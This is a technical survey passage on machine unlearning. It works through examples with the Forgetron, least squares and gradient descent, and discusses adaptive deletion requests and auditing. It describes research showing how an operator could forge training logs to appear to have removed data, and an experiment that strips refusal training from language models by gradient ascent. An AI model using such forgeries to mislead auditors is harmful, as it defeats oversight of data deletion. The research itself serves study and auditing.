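Deletion requests usually come in a series. Ginart and colleagues treat them as a stream and require that, after each one, the model match one trained without any of the examples deleted so far. If deletion is exact for the whole state, it stays exact over successive requests, because each deletion starts from the state that training without the previously deleted examples would have produced. Approximate guarantees can weaken with each request. Huang and Canonne prove that, for methods that store no extra information and leave the model unchanged when no deletion is requested, a guarantee of ε becomes kε after k requests, so ten requests at ε = 0.1 give a guarantee of only ε = 1.

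People may also decide what to delete after seeing what the model does. In an example from Cianfarani and Cohen, Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to request deletion. The operator then updates the model several times in response to other people's requests. After these updates, the model starts to reproduce her personal information, and she asks for its removal. Her request is adaptive, meaning it depends on models the operator has already released. Many definitions cover only requests fixed in advance, and Cianfarani and Cohen note that such definitions remain popular.

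Gupta and colleagues show that a perfect guarantee for fixed deletion requests can fail for adaptive ones. They study SISA, which splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. After a deletion, only the models that used the example need retraining. In their example, the dataset contains every point twice, the split into three parts is random, and each model correctly labels only the points in its own part. The vote is right when the two copies of a point are in different parts, which happens about two-thirds of the time. An adversary requests the deletion of every point that the vote labels correctly. Both copies of each remaining point are in the same part, so the vote labels all of them incorrectly. Full retraining would split the remaining data again at random and label about two-thirds of it correctly.

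The adversary exploits random choices that the operator made during training and did not repeat. A deterministic learner makes no random choices, and Gupta and colleagues note that deterministic methods are already robust to adaptive requests. A procedure that exactly removes any example from any Forgetron run would do so no matter how the requester chose the example.

Adaptive deletion requests, which depend on published results, can reveal deleted data even when the final model exactly matches retraining. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, the model is the sum of its data, and deletion recomputes the sum exactly. The dataset is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first dataset sums to −1, so only the 2 remains. The second sums to 1, so only the −2 remains.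 Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the final sum whether the deleted records included −1 or 1.

Chourasia and Shah conclude that retraining is an unsound standard for privacy. They would instead compare the model after deletion with an outcome that does not depend on the deleted record at all. On influence, their example shows only that part of the deleted record's effect passed through people and not through the learner. The record changed the published sum, and the sum changed who else withdrew their data.

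### When later data depend on the model

An example can also influence a model through later training data. Suppose a film recommender learns from Ann's rating and, as a result, suggests a documentary to Ben. He watches and rates it, and his rating becomes a training example. Ann then asks for her rating to be deleted. Rerunning training on the recorded stream without Ann's rating would still include Ben's, although he might never have seen the documentary if the recommender hadn't learned from hers.

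Cohen and colleagues would keep Ben's rating. Under their definition, "deletion-as-control", the messages that everyone else actually sent must explain the operator's state after a deletion, even if the deleted data influenced those messages. On a public message board, Alice's deletion removes her posts but not Bob's copies of them.

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets a stricter standard, under which the operator's memory and all its communication with other people must be as if Ann had never supplied her data. The recommender violates this standard when Ann's rating changes what Ben sees. Cohen and colleagues object that the standard rules out every service through which users learn about one another, including the message board.

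Garg and colleagues also have to restrict what users do. In one of their examples, a service computes a pseudonym from a user's real name, and the user opens a second account under that pseudonym. If the user deletes the first account, the service can still work out the name from the second. Their definition avoids such cases by assuming that the person who requests deletion sends nothing to other users and asks to delete everything he or she supplied.

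Exact removal of z from the Forgetron, in the sense of the skip counterfactual, means reaching the state that the recorded stream would have produced with z's turn left empty. This definition takes everyone else's data as given, even though later examples might have been different without z. A recommender can be rerun only on the recorded stream, because nobody knows what Ben would have watched otherwise. Similarly, the adversary who defeats budgeted algorithms by always presenting a vector missing from the active set would have sent a different stream if one of the early examples had been absent. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all examples are fixed before training begins, an assumption that the Forgetron's mistake bound doesn't need.

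### What a finished model can prove

An operator who claims to have removed z cannot prove it by showing the final model, because training with or without z can produce the same model. The kernel Perceptron classified the arrow at −60° correctly and did not store it, so its state is the same whether or not that arrow was in the stream. Finding z in an active set is good evidence that the learner used it, but not finding it there is no evidence that the learner didn't use it.

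*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) extends this point to neural networks and to complete training logs. A network usually learns from small batches of examples and averages their effects, so two different batches can produce almost the same update. An operator could find every logged step that used z and replace its batch with one that lacks z but has nearly the same effect. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so an inspector who repeats the steps has to accept small discrepancies. The edited log would therefore appear to come from a run that never used z.

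Thudi and colleagues tested such forgeries on individual training steps of a small network for MNIST digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the parameters produced by the forged and real updates was about one millionth. When the substitutes came from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below one ten-thousandth. They acknowledge that other ways of checking a log might catch these forgeries.

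They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an operator can support a claim to it only by letting outsiders audit that procedure. Their argument rules out any definition that requires only that the final model could have come from the remaining data. It does not rule out the definition of Ginart and colleagues, which concerns what a procedure does on every dataset, but somebody still has to check that the operator ran the procedure. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable", and proposes a statistical test of independence in place of the comparison with a retrained model.

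An auditor who has the recorded stream can rerun the Forgetron without z and check whether the states match. This test relies on the record being complete and genuine. It also cannot show that the operator has kept no other copy of z, which Garg and colleagues note is impossible in general to prove to a user.

### Budgeted forgetting and exact unlearning compared

| | Budgeted forgetting in the Forgetron | Exact unlearning |
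|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A mistake when the active set is full | A deletion request, at any time |
| Who chooses the example | The algorithm, by a fixed rule | The person or authority making the request |
| Target | Accurate predictions with at most B stored examples | The state, or distribution over states, of training without the example |
| Guarantee | A limit on the number of mistakes | Equality with the target, whatever its accuracy |
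| What the operator must store | The current model state | Whatever is needed to compute the target, which may include past examples or earlier states |

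## Does an example's influence end when the Forgetron drops it?

An example influences a Forgetron in two ways. While it is in the active set, it makes a direct contribution by adding its own term to the score of every instance. It also has an indirect influence, because it affects which later examples the algorithm misclassifies and stores, and how much weight they have. Eviction ends the direct contribution immediately, but the indirect influence can continue forever.

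The skip counterfactual separates the two. Let f be the model from the full run and f⁻ the model from the run in which the turn of the deleted example z stays empty. Let σᵢ and σᵢ⁻ be the weights of example i in the two runs, counting a weight as zero if the example is not in store. The difference between the models is then

f(x) − f⁻(x) = σ_z y_z K(x_z, x) + Σ (σᵢ − σᵢ⁻) yᵢ K(xᵢ, x),

where the sum runs over all examples except z. The term in front of the sum is the direct contribution, and the sum is the indirect influence. Both appear in the earlier case of deleting x₂ after two mistakes. The direct contribution was −0.8 K(x₂, x). The indirect influence was (0.64 − 0.8) K(x₁, x), because the mistake on x₂ had shrunk the weight of x₁ one more time. Eviction sets σ_z to zero and leaves the sum as it is.

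A similar split exists for neural networks. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would change if one example were missing from the training step that used it and all later steps used the same data. Under their approximation, the example's effect on the final parameters is its own update, minus a correction for each later example that resembles it. If many texts about quantum computing follow an early one, the model learns much the same thing from them and the early text matters less. But in a language model with 410 million parameters, the examples that mattered most came from a brief period at the start of training and from its late stages, so influence does not simply fade with age.

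The approximation assumes that small changes have small effects, which is not true of the Forgetron. A slight change in a weight affects which examples the algorithm stores only if it turns a correct prediction into a mistake, which adds a whole example to the active set, or a mistake into a correct prediction, which keeps one out.

### What eviction does remove

Once the Forgetron evicts an example, the active set no longer contains the raw record, and predictions no longer include the example's own term. Oldest-first eviction removes each stored example after exactly B further mistakes, regardless of its content.

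Losing these terms can noticeably change how a model predicts. In *Tracking the best hyperplane with a simple budget Perceptron*, Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2007) built streams from 20,000 newswire stories in which the topic to detect changed up to seven times. At some budgets, the Forgetron and the Remove-Oldest Perceptron had lower error rates on these streams than the Perceptron without a budget. Each mistake on the new topic pushed out an example from an old one, which suited the task because, they write, an algorithm facing a new topic "has to basically unlearn the previous one". They measured errors on the new topic, but a model can do well there even if the old examples still affect what it stores.

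### A stream in which the influence never ends

A budget of 1 is enough to show the indirect influence. The mistake bound does not cover so small a budget, but the update rule is the same. The instances are again arrows of length 1, with the dot product as the kernel. They arrive at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on, and every label is +1. The score of a new arrow is the stored arrow's weight times the cosine of the angle between them. The model is therefore right about an arrow 60° from the stored one and wrong about an arrow 120° from it. The example to delete is the 0° arrow from round 1.

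| Round | New arrow | Full run | In store afterwards | Run without the first arrow | In store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | mistake | 0° | empty turn | – |
| 2 | 60° | correct | 0° | mistake | 60° |
| 3 | 120° | mistake | 120° | correct | 60° |
| 4 | 180° | correct | 120° | mistake | 180° |
| 5 | 240° | mistake | 240° | correct | 180° |
| 6 | 300° | correct | 240° | mistake | 300° |

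The full run evicts the first arrow, at 0°, in round 3, but the two models stay 60° apart forever. They stay apart because the run without that arrow repeats each step of the full run one round later, rotated by 60°, and the stream also turns by 60° each round. From round 2 on, exactly one of the two models errs in each round, and they always classify a third of all possible arrows differently. Comparing their error rates would not reveal this difference, because each model errs in every second round.

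Shrinking doesn't change this pattern, because it multiplies the score by a positive factor and only the score's sign determines whether the algorithm errs. All three versions of the Forgetron therefore store the same arrows as the Remove-Oldest Perceptron. The pattern also survives if each arrow moves by any amount below 15°. It doesn't depend on the new arrow at 0° in round 7 either. If the stream turns by 61° per round, no arrow repeats for 360 rounds, and the two runs still err alternately.

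Hu and colleagues rely on updates that never move two models further apart when both process the same example. The Forgetron's update lacks this property, because one model may add an example that the other classifies correctly.

The indirect influence here is opposite in sign to the direct contribution. While the 0° arrow, labelled +1, was stored, it raised the score of arrows near 0°. After round 3, the full run stores the arrow at 120° and gives an arrow at 0° a negative score, so it predicts −1 for the arrow it was trained on as +1. The run that never had the 0° arrow stores the one at 60° instead and gives an arrow at 0° a positive score.

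In the basic version, the weights also contain information about the evicted arrow. For B = 1, the norm cap U is about 0.425 and takes effect on every mistake, so the 0° arrow has a weight of 0.425 after round 1. In round 3, the algorithm adds the arrow at 120° and shrinks the model by

φ = U / √(U² + 1 + 2U cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the old arrow and the new one. With θ = 120°, φ is about 0.489, and this becomes the weight of the remaining arrow. Anyone who knows the rest of the stream and the missing label can solve the equation for θ and conclude that the evicted arrow was at 0° or 240°. An arrow at 240° would have caused a mistake in round 2, after which the store would contain the arrow at 60°. Only 0° is left. The raw record has gone from the active set, but an observer can still calculate it from the weight of its successor. With a larger budget, φ depends on all the stored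 examples together, so one weight does not single out an evicted example in this way.

### The same effect with larger budgets

A larger budget does not solve the problem. For any budget B of at least 2, the example uses a fixed unit vector e and B − 1 planes orthogonal to e and to one another. Each cycle presents e and then one unit vector from each plane, always in the same order. The vector from each plane turns by 120° from one cycle to the next, and every label is again +1.

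In the first cycle, the algorithm has stored no relevant vectors, so every score is zero and every vector counts as a mistake. In later cycles, when a vector arrives, the store still contains the previous vector from the same plane. The two are 120° apart, so the score is negative and the algorithm errs again. The planes therefore cause B − 1 mistakes per cycle, whatever happens to e.

The algorithm classifies e correctly if e is in the store, and otherwise makes a mistake and adds it. Once added, e is evicted after B further mistakes. The planes cause only B − 1 mistakes per cycle, so e is still in the store when it next appears, and the first plane vector after that evicts it. When e appears in the following cycle, it is missing, so the algorithm adds it again. The full run therefore adds e in cycles 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the first e is deleted, the algorithm adds e in cycles 2, 4, 6 and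 so on, so the two runs never add e in the same cycle.

For B = 3, with p and q as the vectors from the two planes and subscripts for the cycle, the stores at the end of each cycle are as follows, with the oldest example first:

| Cycle | Full run | Run without the first e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, p₁, q₁ | p₁, q₁ |
| 2 | q₁, p₂, q₂ | e, p₂, q₂ |
| 3 | e, p₃, q₃ | q₂, p₃, q₃ |
| 4 | q₃, p₄, q₄ | e, p₄, q₄ |

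Each score depends only on e or on stored vectors from one plane, so shrinking cannot change its sign here either. The result holds for the basic and self-tuned versions of the Forgetron, but the greedy version may evict a different example. The mistake bound covers B = 1,000, for which the construction needs 1,999 dimensions.

Matching predictions at one moment do not show that the influence of the first e has ended. In cycle 2 of the self-tuned version, the full run has just classified the second e correctly, and the other run has just stored it. After three mistakes and no evictions, both models hold e, p₁ and q₁, each with a weight of 1, so they give every possible instance the same score. They differ only in the order of their examples. On the next mistake, the full run evicts e, its oldest example, while the other run evicts p₁ because e is its newest.

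Stewart (2026), in *Form and Function*, measured a similar effect in an online version of L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses a limited memory of recent steps to estimate how the loss curves. New entries push out old ones, so a deleted example's entries soon disappear. In simulated streams, Stewart compared the optimizer's state with the state it would have reached without the deleted examples. For recent examples, whose entries were still in memory, the distance between the two states was about 331. For randomly chosen past examples, the distance was still about 188, although none of their entries remained, so erasing affected entries did not help. Stewart concludes that clearing the memory this way "should not be confused with full unlearning".

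L-BFGS also has a separate set of parameters that every example changes, so an example's influence can clearly remain there. The Forgetron's model consists only of stored examples and their weights, so an evicted example can influence it only through the examples that came after it.

### When the two runs merge

Eviction sometimes ends an example's influence. A full active set holds the latest B mistakes, so the full run and the run without z store the same examples once their latest B mistakes fall in the same rounds. If z never changed whether a later prediction was right, this happens by the time the full run evicts z. Otherwise, the runs must share B consecutive mistakes, and any mistake that only one of them makes restarts the count. With B = 1,000 and an error rate of 5 per cent, an unbroken series takes about 20,000 rounds.

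In the Remove-Oldest Perceptron, every weight is 1, so the two runs are in the same state once they store the same examples in the same order. They then stay identical on all later examples, which means eviction has removed the dropped example's influence exactly.

For the two runs of the basic Forgetron to produce the same model, the stored examples must also have equal weights. The weights are equal if the norm cap had no effect on the latest B mistakes in either run, because the shrinking factor φ was then the same constant each time. If the cap did take effect, φ depended on the norm of the whole model, including examples that may have been in only one of the two stores. The runs can then store the same examples with different weights.

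Even when both runs of the self-tuned version hold the same examples with the same weights, they may not have merged, because the counters M and Q cover the entire history. The earlier stream of unrelated instances, with B = 1,000, illustrates a possible consequence. Both runs make a mistake on every instance, and the example to delete is again the first.

The full run evicts the example in round 1,001 without any shrinking. Both runs then store the examples from rounds 2 to 1,001, each with a weight of 1, so their models are identical. But the full run has M = 1,001 and Q = 1, while the other has M = 1,000 and Q = 0. The algorithm may shrink less when (15/32)M − Q is larger, and this margin is about 468.2 in the full run and 468.75 in the other.

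The difference has no effect for the next 881 rounds, in which both runs evict their oldest example at full weight and their models stay identical. In round 1,883, the full run reaches its limit and has to multiply all its weights by about 0.41. The other run is one mistake behind and leaves its weights at 1. It shrinks them by the same factor in round 1,884, but by then the full run has to shrink its weights again:

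| After round | Full run, newest example | Full run, all others | Other run, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,882 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,883 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 1,884 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

After round 1,883, one model is a multiple of the other, so both give every instance the same label. After round 1,884, the newest example has about 2.4 times the weight of any other in the full run but no more weight than the others in the second run, so the models can now give the same instance different labels. The deleted example had been out of the store for 883 rounds, and the two models had made the same predictions for nearly all that time.

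Checking only the active set would have missed this, because the difference was only in the counters. Resetting both counters to fixed values would make the two states equal, but the algorithm would no longer follow the rule its mistake bound depends on.

### A model that stops erring stops forgetting

The Forgetron changes its stored examples only when it makes a mistake, so a more accurate classifier keeps personal data for longer. With a budget of B = 1,000 examples, an example stays for about 100,000 rounds at an error rate of 1 per cent and about a million at 0.1 per cent. If the mistakes stop, the raw record is never removed, which is hard to reconcile with a legal duty to erase it "without undue delay".

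The indirect influence of an example that has already left can become permanent in the same way. Suppose the stream with B = 1 changes after round 3, and every later arrow points along 90° with label +1. The full run stores the arrow at 120°, and the other run stores the one at 60°. Both are 30° from the new arrows, so both models are right every time and neither changes again. A million rounds later, the full run still labels an arrow at −10° as −1, while the other run labels it +1. This is an easy stream, since a classifier pointing along 60° gets every arrow right, including the deleted one.

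More training data therefore does not necessarily remove an old example's influence. The two models stay different on both streams, although they keep changing on the stream that keeps turning and never change on this one.

### Random eviction

The Randomized Budget Perceptron of Cavallanti and colleagues has no shrinking step. Once its store of B examples is full, it makes room on each mistake by dropping one at random, each with probability 1/B. On average, each drop multiplies the old part of the model by 1 − 1/B, so older examples fade much as they do in the Forgetron. In any single run, however, an example keeps its full weight until it is dropped.

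Random eviction sets no deadline for removing the raw record. With B = 1,000, an example has a 37 per cent chance of still being stored after 1,000 further mistakes, by which point the basic and self-tuned Forgetrons would certainly have evicted it. The chance falls to 1 per cent only after about 4,600 mistakes. Cavallanti and colleagues note that in the newswire experiments, the random method always retained some examples from every earlier topic.

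One advantage of the Randomized Budget Perceptron is that an example's age no longer matters. In the stream with e and the planes, both runs store the same examples after the second appearance of e and differ only in their order. The Randomized Budget Perceptron does not use the order, and all its weights are 1, so from then on the two runs have the same distribution over all future states. This meets the definition of exact unlearning. With oldest-first eviction, the same two runs stay different forever.

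But the advantage depends on the stream. With a budget of 1, there is only one example to drop, so random eviction behaves exactly like the Remove-Oldest Perceptron, and the turning arrows keep the two models 60° apart.

Accuracy is not a strong reason to prefer either rule. Dekel and colleagues found that the random method's average error was close to the self-tuned Forgetron's. The random method's error varied considerably between runs on the same data, and the self-tuned Forgetron did better about half the time.

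### Methods that preserve the contribution on purpose

Other budgeted algorithms avoid eviction because it throws away useful information. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) divides budget methods into removal, projection and merging. The Forgetron uses removal, which deletes the dropped example's term. Projection and merging transfer some or all of that term to what is still stored.

Orabona, Keshet and Caputo (2008), in *The Projectron*, apply projection before an example enters the store. After a mistake, their algorithm computes the combination of stored examples that comes closest to the new one. If the distance between them is at most a threshold η, it adds this combination to the model by adjusting the existing weights and does not store the new example. Otherwise, it stores the example as the Perceptron would. The algorithm never evicts an example, but the store still stays finite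 for any η above zero, although its final size is not known in advance.

For example, the Projectron might receive three arrows labelled +1, at 0°, 90° and 150° in that order. The first two each score zero, which counts as a mistake, so each is stored with a weight of 1. The third scores −0.866 + 0.5 = −0.366, another mistake. It equals −0.866 times the first arrow plus 0.5 times the second, so the distance is zero and the Projectron does not store it. Instead, the two stored weights change from 1 and 1 to 0.134 and 1.5. The model is now exactly what the Perceptron would have after storing all three arrows. The third arrow was never in the active set, but its whole contribution is in the model, and no later eviction will remove it.

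In some cases, most of the examples that change a model are never stored. On 10,000 synthetic points with a tenth of the labels flipped, the Projectron made about 1,870 mistakes and stored about 109 examples in its active set. The other 1,760 or so changed the weights directly, but a search of the active set would not find them.

Ahpatron, a later algorithm by Liao and colleagues, drops the half of its examples with the smallest weights when its store is full. It projects their part of the model onto the other half to "keep as much information as possible". *Online AUC Optimization Based on Second-order Surrogate Loss* (2025) also describes an algorithm that drops the oldest example from a full buffer, as the Forgetron does, but transfers its weight to one of the remaining examples "to avoid information loss".

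Merging replaces two stored examples with one new vector that approximates their joint contribution. *Multi-Merge Budget Maintenance for Stochastic Gradient Descent SVM Training* (2018) reports that simply removing examples gave unstable and poor results for a related kernel classifier, while merging worked as well as projection and took less computation. The new vector is generally not a training example, so merging removes both raw records from the store but keeps their contributions, with no separate term for either that an operator could delete.

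## Does order dependence by itself rule out exact removal?

The order in which examples arrive affects which ones the Forgetron stores and how much weight each has. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can take an example out later without rerunning everything that came after it. The argument has three steps:

1. The final model depends on the order of the training examples.
2. Therefore, later updates depend on earlier examples.
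3. Therefore, nobody can remove an example's influence without redoing the updates that followed it.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument about neural networks in *Machine Unlearning*, the paper that introduced SISA. They write that training is incremental, so once a network has learned from an example, all later updates "will depend, in some implicit way, on that training point". An operator who did not save the earlier parameters has to retrain.

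Later updates in neural networks do depend on earlier examples, but order dependence alone doesn't imply this. Some learners give different results for different orders even though no later update depends on an earlier example. Exact unlearning also doesn't require a learner to ignore order, because the remaining examples keep their order in the skip counterfactual. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) contrasts unlearning with history independence, a stronger property of data structures that forbids the stored data from depending even on the order in which the surviving items arrived.

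### Least squares with a forgetting factor

Least squares fits a model by minimizing the sum of its squared errors. Engineers who track changing signals often add a forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of old measurements in every round. With a single parameter θ, the estimate after round k minimizes

Σ λ^(k−j) (yⱼ − xⱼθ)².

The solution is θ = b/A, where A = Σ λ^(k−j) xⱼ² and b = Σ λ^(k−j) xⱼyⱼ. The learner needs to store only these two sums. In each round, it multiplies both by λ, then adds x² to A and xy to b.

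Suppose that λ is 0.5, x is always 1, and y takes the values 2, 4 and 6. After the third round, the sums consist of the following terms:

| Round | y | Weight | Term in A | Term in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum | | | 1.75 | 8.5 |

The estimate is 8.5/1.75, or about 4.857. If the first two values swap places, b is 8 and the estimate is about 4.571, so the estimate depends on the order of the values.

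To delete the second example, the operator subtracts its terms, 0.5 from A and 2 from b. The new estimate is 6.5/1.25 = 5.2, exactly the result of the skip counterfactual. In that run, no example arrives in round 2, but the sums still halve because the discount depends on how many rounds have passed. The 2 therefore ends with a weight of 0.25 and the 6 with a weight of 1, as before. The second step of the argument fails here because the 6 would have added 1 to A and 6 to b whatever came before it.

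The operator does need to know when the deleted example arrived. The values 4, 3 and 6 also give A = 1.75 and b = 8.5, but the 4 now comes first and has a weight of 0.25, so removing it should give 7.5/1.5 = 5 instead of 5.2. Given the sums and the value 4, a procedure can be right in both cases only if it also has the round number.

Closing the gap is harder. If the 6 moved up to round 2, the 2 would have a weight of 0.5 and the estimate would be 7/1.5, or about 4.667. The operator cannot compute this estimate from the sums alone, even with the deleted example's round number. The values 6, 4 and 5 produce the same sums as 2, 4 and 6, but deleting the 4 and closing the gap would then give about 5.333. The operator would have to double the weight of every example older than the deleted one, and the sums do not separate older terms from newer ones. A copy of the sums from just before round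 2 would supply the missing information.

Eviction can also be exact for this type of learner. Stotsky (2025), in *Performance Enhancement of the Recursive Least Squares Algorithms with Rank Two Updates*, estimates signals in electricity grids from a moving window of the latest w measurements, with a forgetting factor inside the window. The algorithm resembles the Forgetron in that each round it shrinks the old terms, adds the new measurement and drops the oldest, whose weight has by then fallen to λ^w. With a window of 2, the example above loses its first value in round 3, and the estimate becomes 8/1.5, or about 5.333, whatever that value was. Here, shrinking and eviction together remove the dropped example's influence, apart from rounding errors. These errors accumulate over many updates, and Stotsky discusses extra steps to correct them.

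### Feedback is the obstacle

The same reasoning applies to any learner whose state s follows the rule

sₜ = T sₜ₋₁ + g(xₜ, yₜ),

where T is a fixed linear operation, such as multiplying by λ, and g depends only on the current example. After n rounds, an example from round u has contributed Tⁿ⁻ᵘ g(x_u, y_u), and subtracting this term gives the skip counterfactual exactly. If T changes nothing, the order of the examples is irrelevant. Otherwise it usually matters, but removal is equally exact.

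Feedback, where an example's contribution depends on the model already in place, is what prevents simple subtraction. An update formula can use the current model without creating such feedback. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) describes how to compute the discounted estimate by correcting the previous one in proportion to its prediction error. After the values 2 and 4, the estimate is about 3.333, so its error on the 6 is 2.667. Dividing this error by A = 1.75 and adding the result to the old estimate gives 4.857 again. This is still the ratio of two sums whose terms don't depend on the model.

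Cao and Yang made a similar distinction in 2015. They rewrite learning algorithms to use the training data only through sums. If an algorithm's sums are all fixed in advance, subtracting an example's terms gives the same model as retraining. Subtraction took less than a second for Zozzle, the detector that took more than a day to retrain. But in gradient descent and k-means clustering, each new sum depends on earlier results, so a change in one iteration can affect all later ones.

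For these algorithms, Cao and Yang subtract the example from the latest sums and continue training until the model settles again. The result is exact if the model can settle in only one state. This would not work for the Forgetron, which processes each example once and has no unique final state. On the stream that ended with repeated arrows at 90°, the two runs settled on different models.

A learner without feedback can remove single examples even after training on a long sequence of tasks. In *Towards Efficient and Exact Forgetting Services in Pre-Trained-Model-based Continual Learning*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) train a least-squares classifier on the outputs of a fixed neural network and discard the data after each task. To delete an example, they need only that example, the classifier and a stored matrix that summarizes the remaining data. The result is the same as retraining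 without the example. They attribute the difficulty of exact removal in other methods to gradient-based updates, which they say make learning "complex, entangled, and incremental".

Their classifier gives old and new examples equal weight, so it doesn't depend on their order. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) proves this for a similar classifier and shows that additions and deletions can come in any sequence. But order independence alone doesn't guarantee exact removal. A learner that stores only the largest value so far gives the same result in any order, but after deleting that value it has no record of the second largest. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal study this problem of missing information in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026).

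### Subtracting a stored term from the Forgetron

The Forgetron's model is a weighted sum, so deleting a stored example's term looks like the subtraction in least squares. Shrinking by a constant factor would not be a serious problem. In the earlier case with φ = 0.8, the operator could delete x₂ and then divide the weight of x₁ by 0.8 to undo the extra shrinking.

The feedback arises because the algorithm stores an example only after a mistake. In the stream of turning arrows, the algorithm had stored the arrow at 0°, so it made no mistake on the arrow at 60° and didn't store it. Subtracting the first arrow after round 2 therefore leaves an empty model. Without the first arrow, the algorithm would have stored the arrow at 60°, and subtraction can't add that missing term.

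Subtraction can also leave a term that a run without the deleted example would not have stored. Suppose three arrows with label +1 arrive at 90°, 180° and 30°, and the budget is large enough for all of them. The second is perpendicular to the first, so it scores zero and enters the store. In the self-tuned version, the third then scores 0.5 − 0.866 = −0.366, another mistake, so it is stored too. Without the arrow at 180°, it would have scored 0.5 and not been stored. Deleting the arrow at 180° therefore leaves the arrows at 90° and 30° in the store, but a run without it would have stored only the one at 90°.

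The shrinking factor is a second source of feedback. One example can change the weights of later examples through the norm cap or the self-tuned version's counters, even if it doesn't change any prediction from right to wrong.

Subtraction is sometimes exact. If the kernel value between the deleted example and every later one is zero, the deleted example cannot have affected any later prediction. If the self-tuned version also has not yet filled its store, the operator only needs to delete the example and reduce M by one. In general, the operator would have to check whether the deletion changes any later prediction from right to wrong or the reverse. This check requires all the later examples, including those the Forgetron classified correctly and never stored.

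### Gradient descent

Even in a simple case, each update in online gradient descent depends on the current estimate. With the loss ½(w − a)² and a constant step size of 0.5, each update moves the estimate w halfway to the new value a. Starting from 0, the values 2, 4 and 6 give estimates of 1, 2.5 and 4.25. Without the 4, the estimates are 1 and 3.5.

Recording every update and reversing the ones that used the deleted example can give the wrong result, because later updates depend on earlier ones. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021) describe an existing method of this type, amnesiac machine learning, in *Unrolling SGD*. In the example, the 4 moved the estimate from 1 to 2.5, so reversing its update means subtracting 1.5 from the final estimate of 4.25. This gives 2.75, whereas training without the 4 gives 3.5. The 4 had also shortened the next step, which started closer to 6. Each later step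 halves any earlier difference, so the operator should have subtracted only half of 1.5, or 0.75.

For a neural network, the effect of later steps is much harder to calculate. Thudi and colleagues approximate the weights after t steps of gradient descent as

wₜ ≈ w₀ − η Σ gᵢ + Σ f(i),

where η is the step size and gᵢ is the gradient for the data used in step i, calculated at the initial weights w₀. The first sum is the same in any order. The second corrects for the fact that the weights had already moved by the time of each step:

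f(i) = −η Hᵢ (−η Σ gⱼ + Σ f(j)).

Both sums in this formula run over the steps before i. The Hessian Hᵢ measures how the gradient for step i changes as the weights change. Each correction therefore contains all the earlier ones.

In the small example, the Hessian is always 1 and the expansion is exact. For the values 2, 4 and 6, the gradient terms contribute 6 and the corrections −1.75, which gives 4.25. If the 4 moves to the front, the gradient terms still contribute 6, but the corrections total −2 and the estimate is 4.

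Thudi and colleagues propose single gradient unlearning, which removes only the deleted example's gradient term. Here it subtracts 2 and gives 2.25, while the correct result is 3.5. The method leaves the corrections at −1.75, but they should change to −0.5. The error shrinks quickly as the step size η decreases, because the largest corrections are proportional to η². With a step size of 0.1, the method gives 0.722 instead of 0.78.

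Removing the deleted example from the corrections as well would take too much computation. The largest corrections alone include t − 1 terms that involve the example, and each term takes at least as much computation as a gradient. If every step uses one example, computing these terms takes at least as much computation as training. Thudi and colleagues therefore accept the remaining error and add a penalty during training that keeps the weights closer to their starting point.

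They tested the penalty on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to classify film reviews. The distance between the weights after unlearning and after retraining fell from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent. This reduction is useful, but even the strongest penalty did not make removal exact. It left a distance of 0.48 and reduced accuracy to 85 per cent.

The expansion separates terms that depend on order from terms that don't, but order dependence alone doesn't make removal computationally intensive. The discounted sums also depended on order, and removing an example from each took one subtraction. The corrections take a lot of computation because they combine the deleted example with every other example in the run.

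### Path dependence in language models

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models trained in stages, as most language models are. They define retrain equivalence as keeping the average squared difference between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set within some tolerance. They consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be deleted, and assume that these methods do not use the order of the stages.

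Their theorem concerns linear regression on two datasets, A and B. One model trains on A and then B, the other on B and then A. Each stage minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, μ times the squared distance from the previous parameters. Both models then undergo gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by increasing the error on the data to be deleted. If Δₜ is the difference between their parameters after t steps, then

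Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where I is the identity matrix, X contains the inputs of the k examples to be deleted and η is the step size. Any initial difference in the directions of these inputs grows exponentially. After enough steps, the two models cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

An example with one parameter shows why. Let A contain only the value 2 and B only the value 4, with x = 1 and μ = 1, so that each stage moves the parameter halfway to its value. Training on A first gives 2.5, and training on B first gives 2. Training on A alone gives 1. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.05 increases the distance from 4 by 10 per cent per step. The model trained on B last comes closest to 1 after seven steps, and the model trained on B first after four. Both then move past 1. An operator who knows the order can choose when to stop, but no single number of steps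 brings both models closest to 1.

Yu and colleagues then tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each model in four stages, which covered instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three stayed in the same order. After training, they tried to remove the refusal data with gradient ascent or one of two related methods, negative preference optimization (NPO) and its simplified version, SimNPO.

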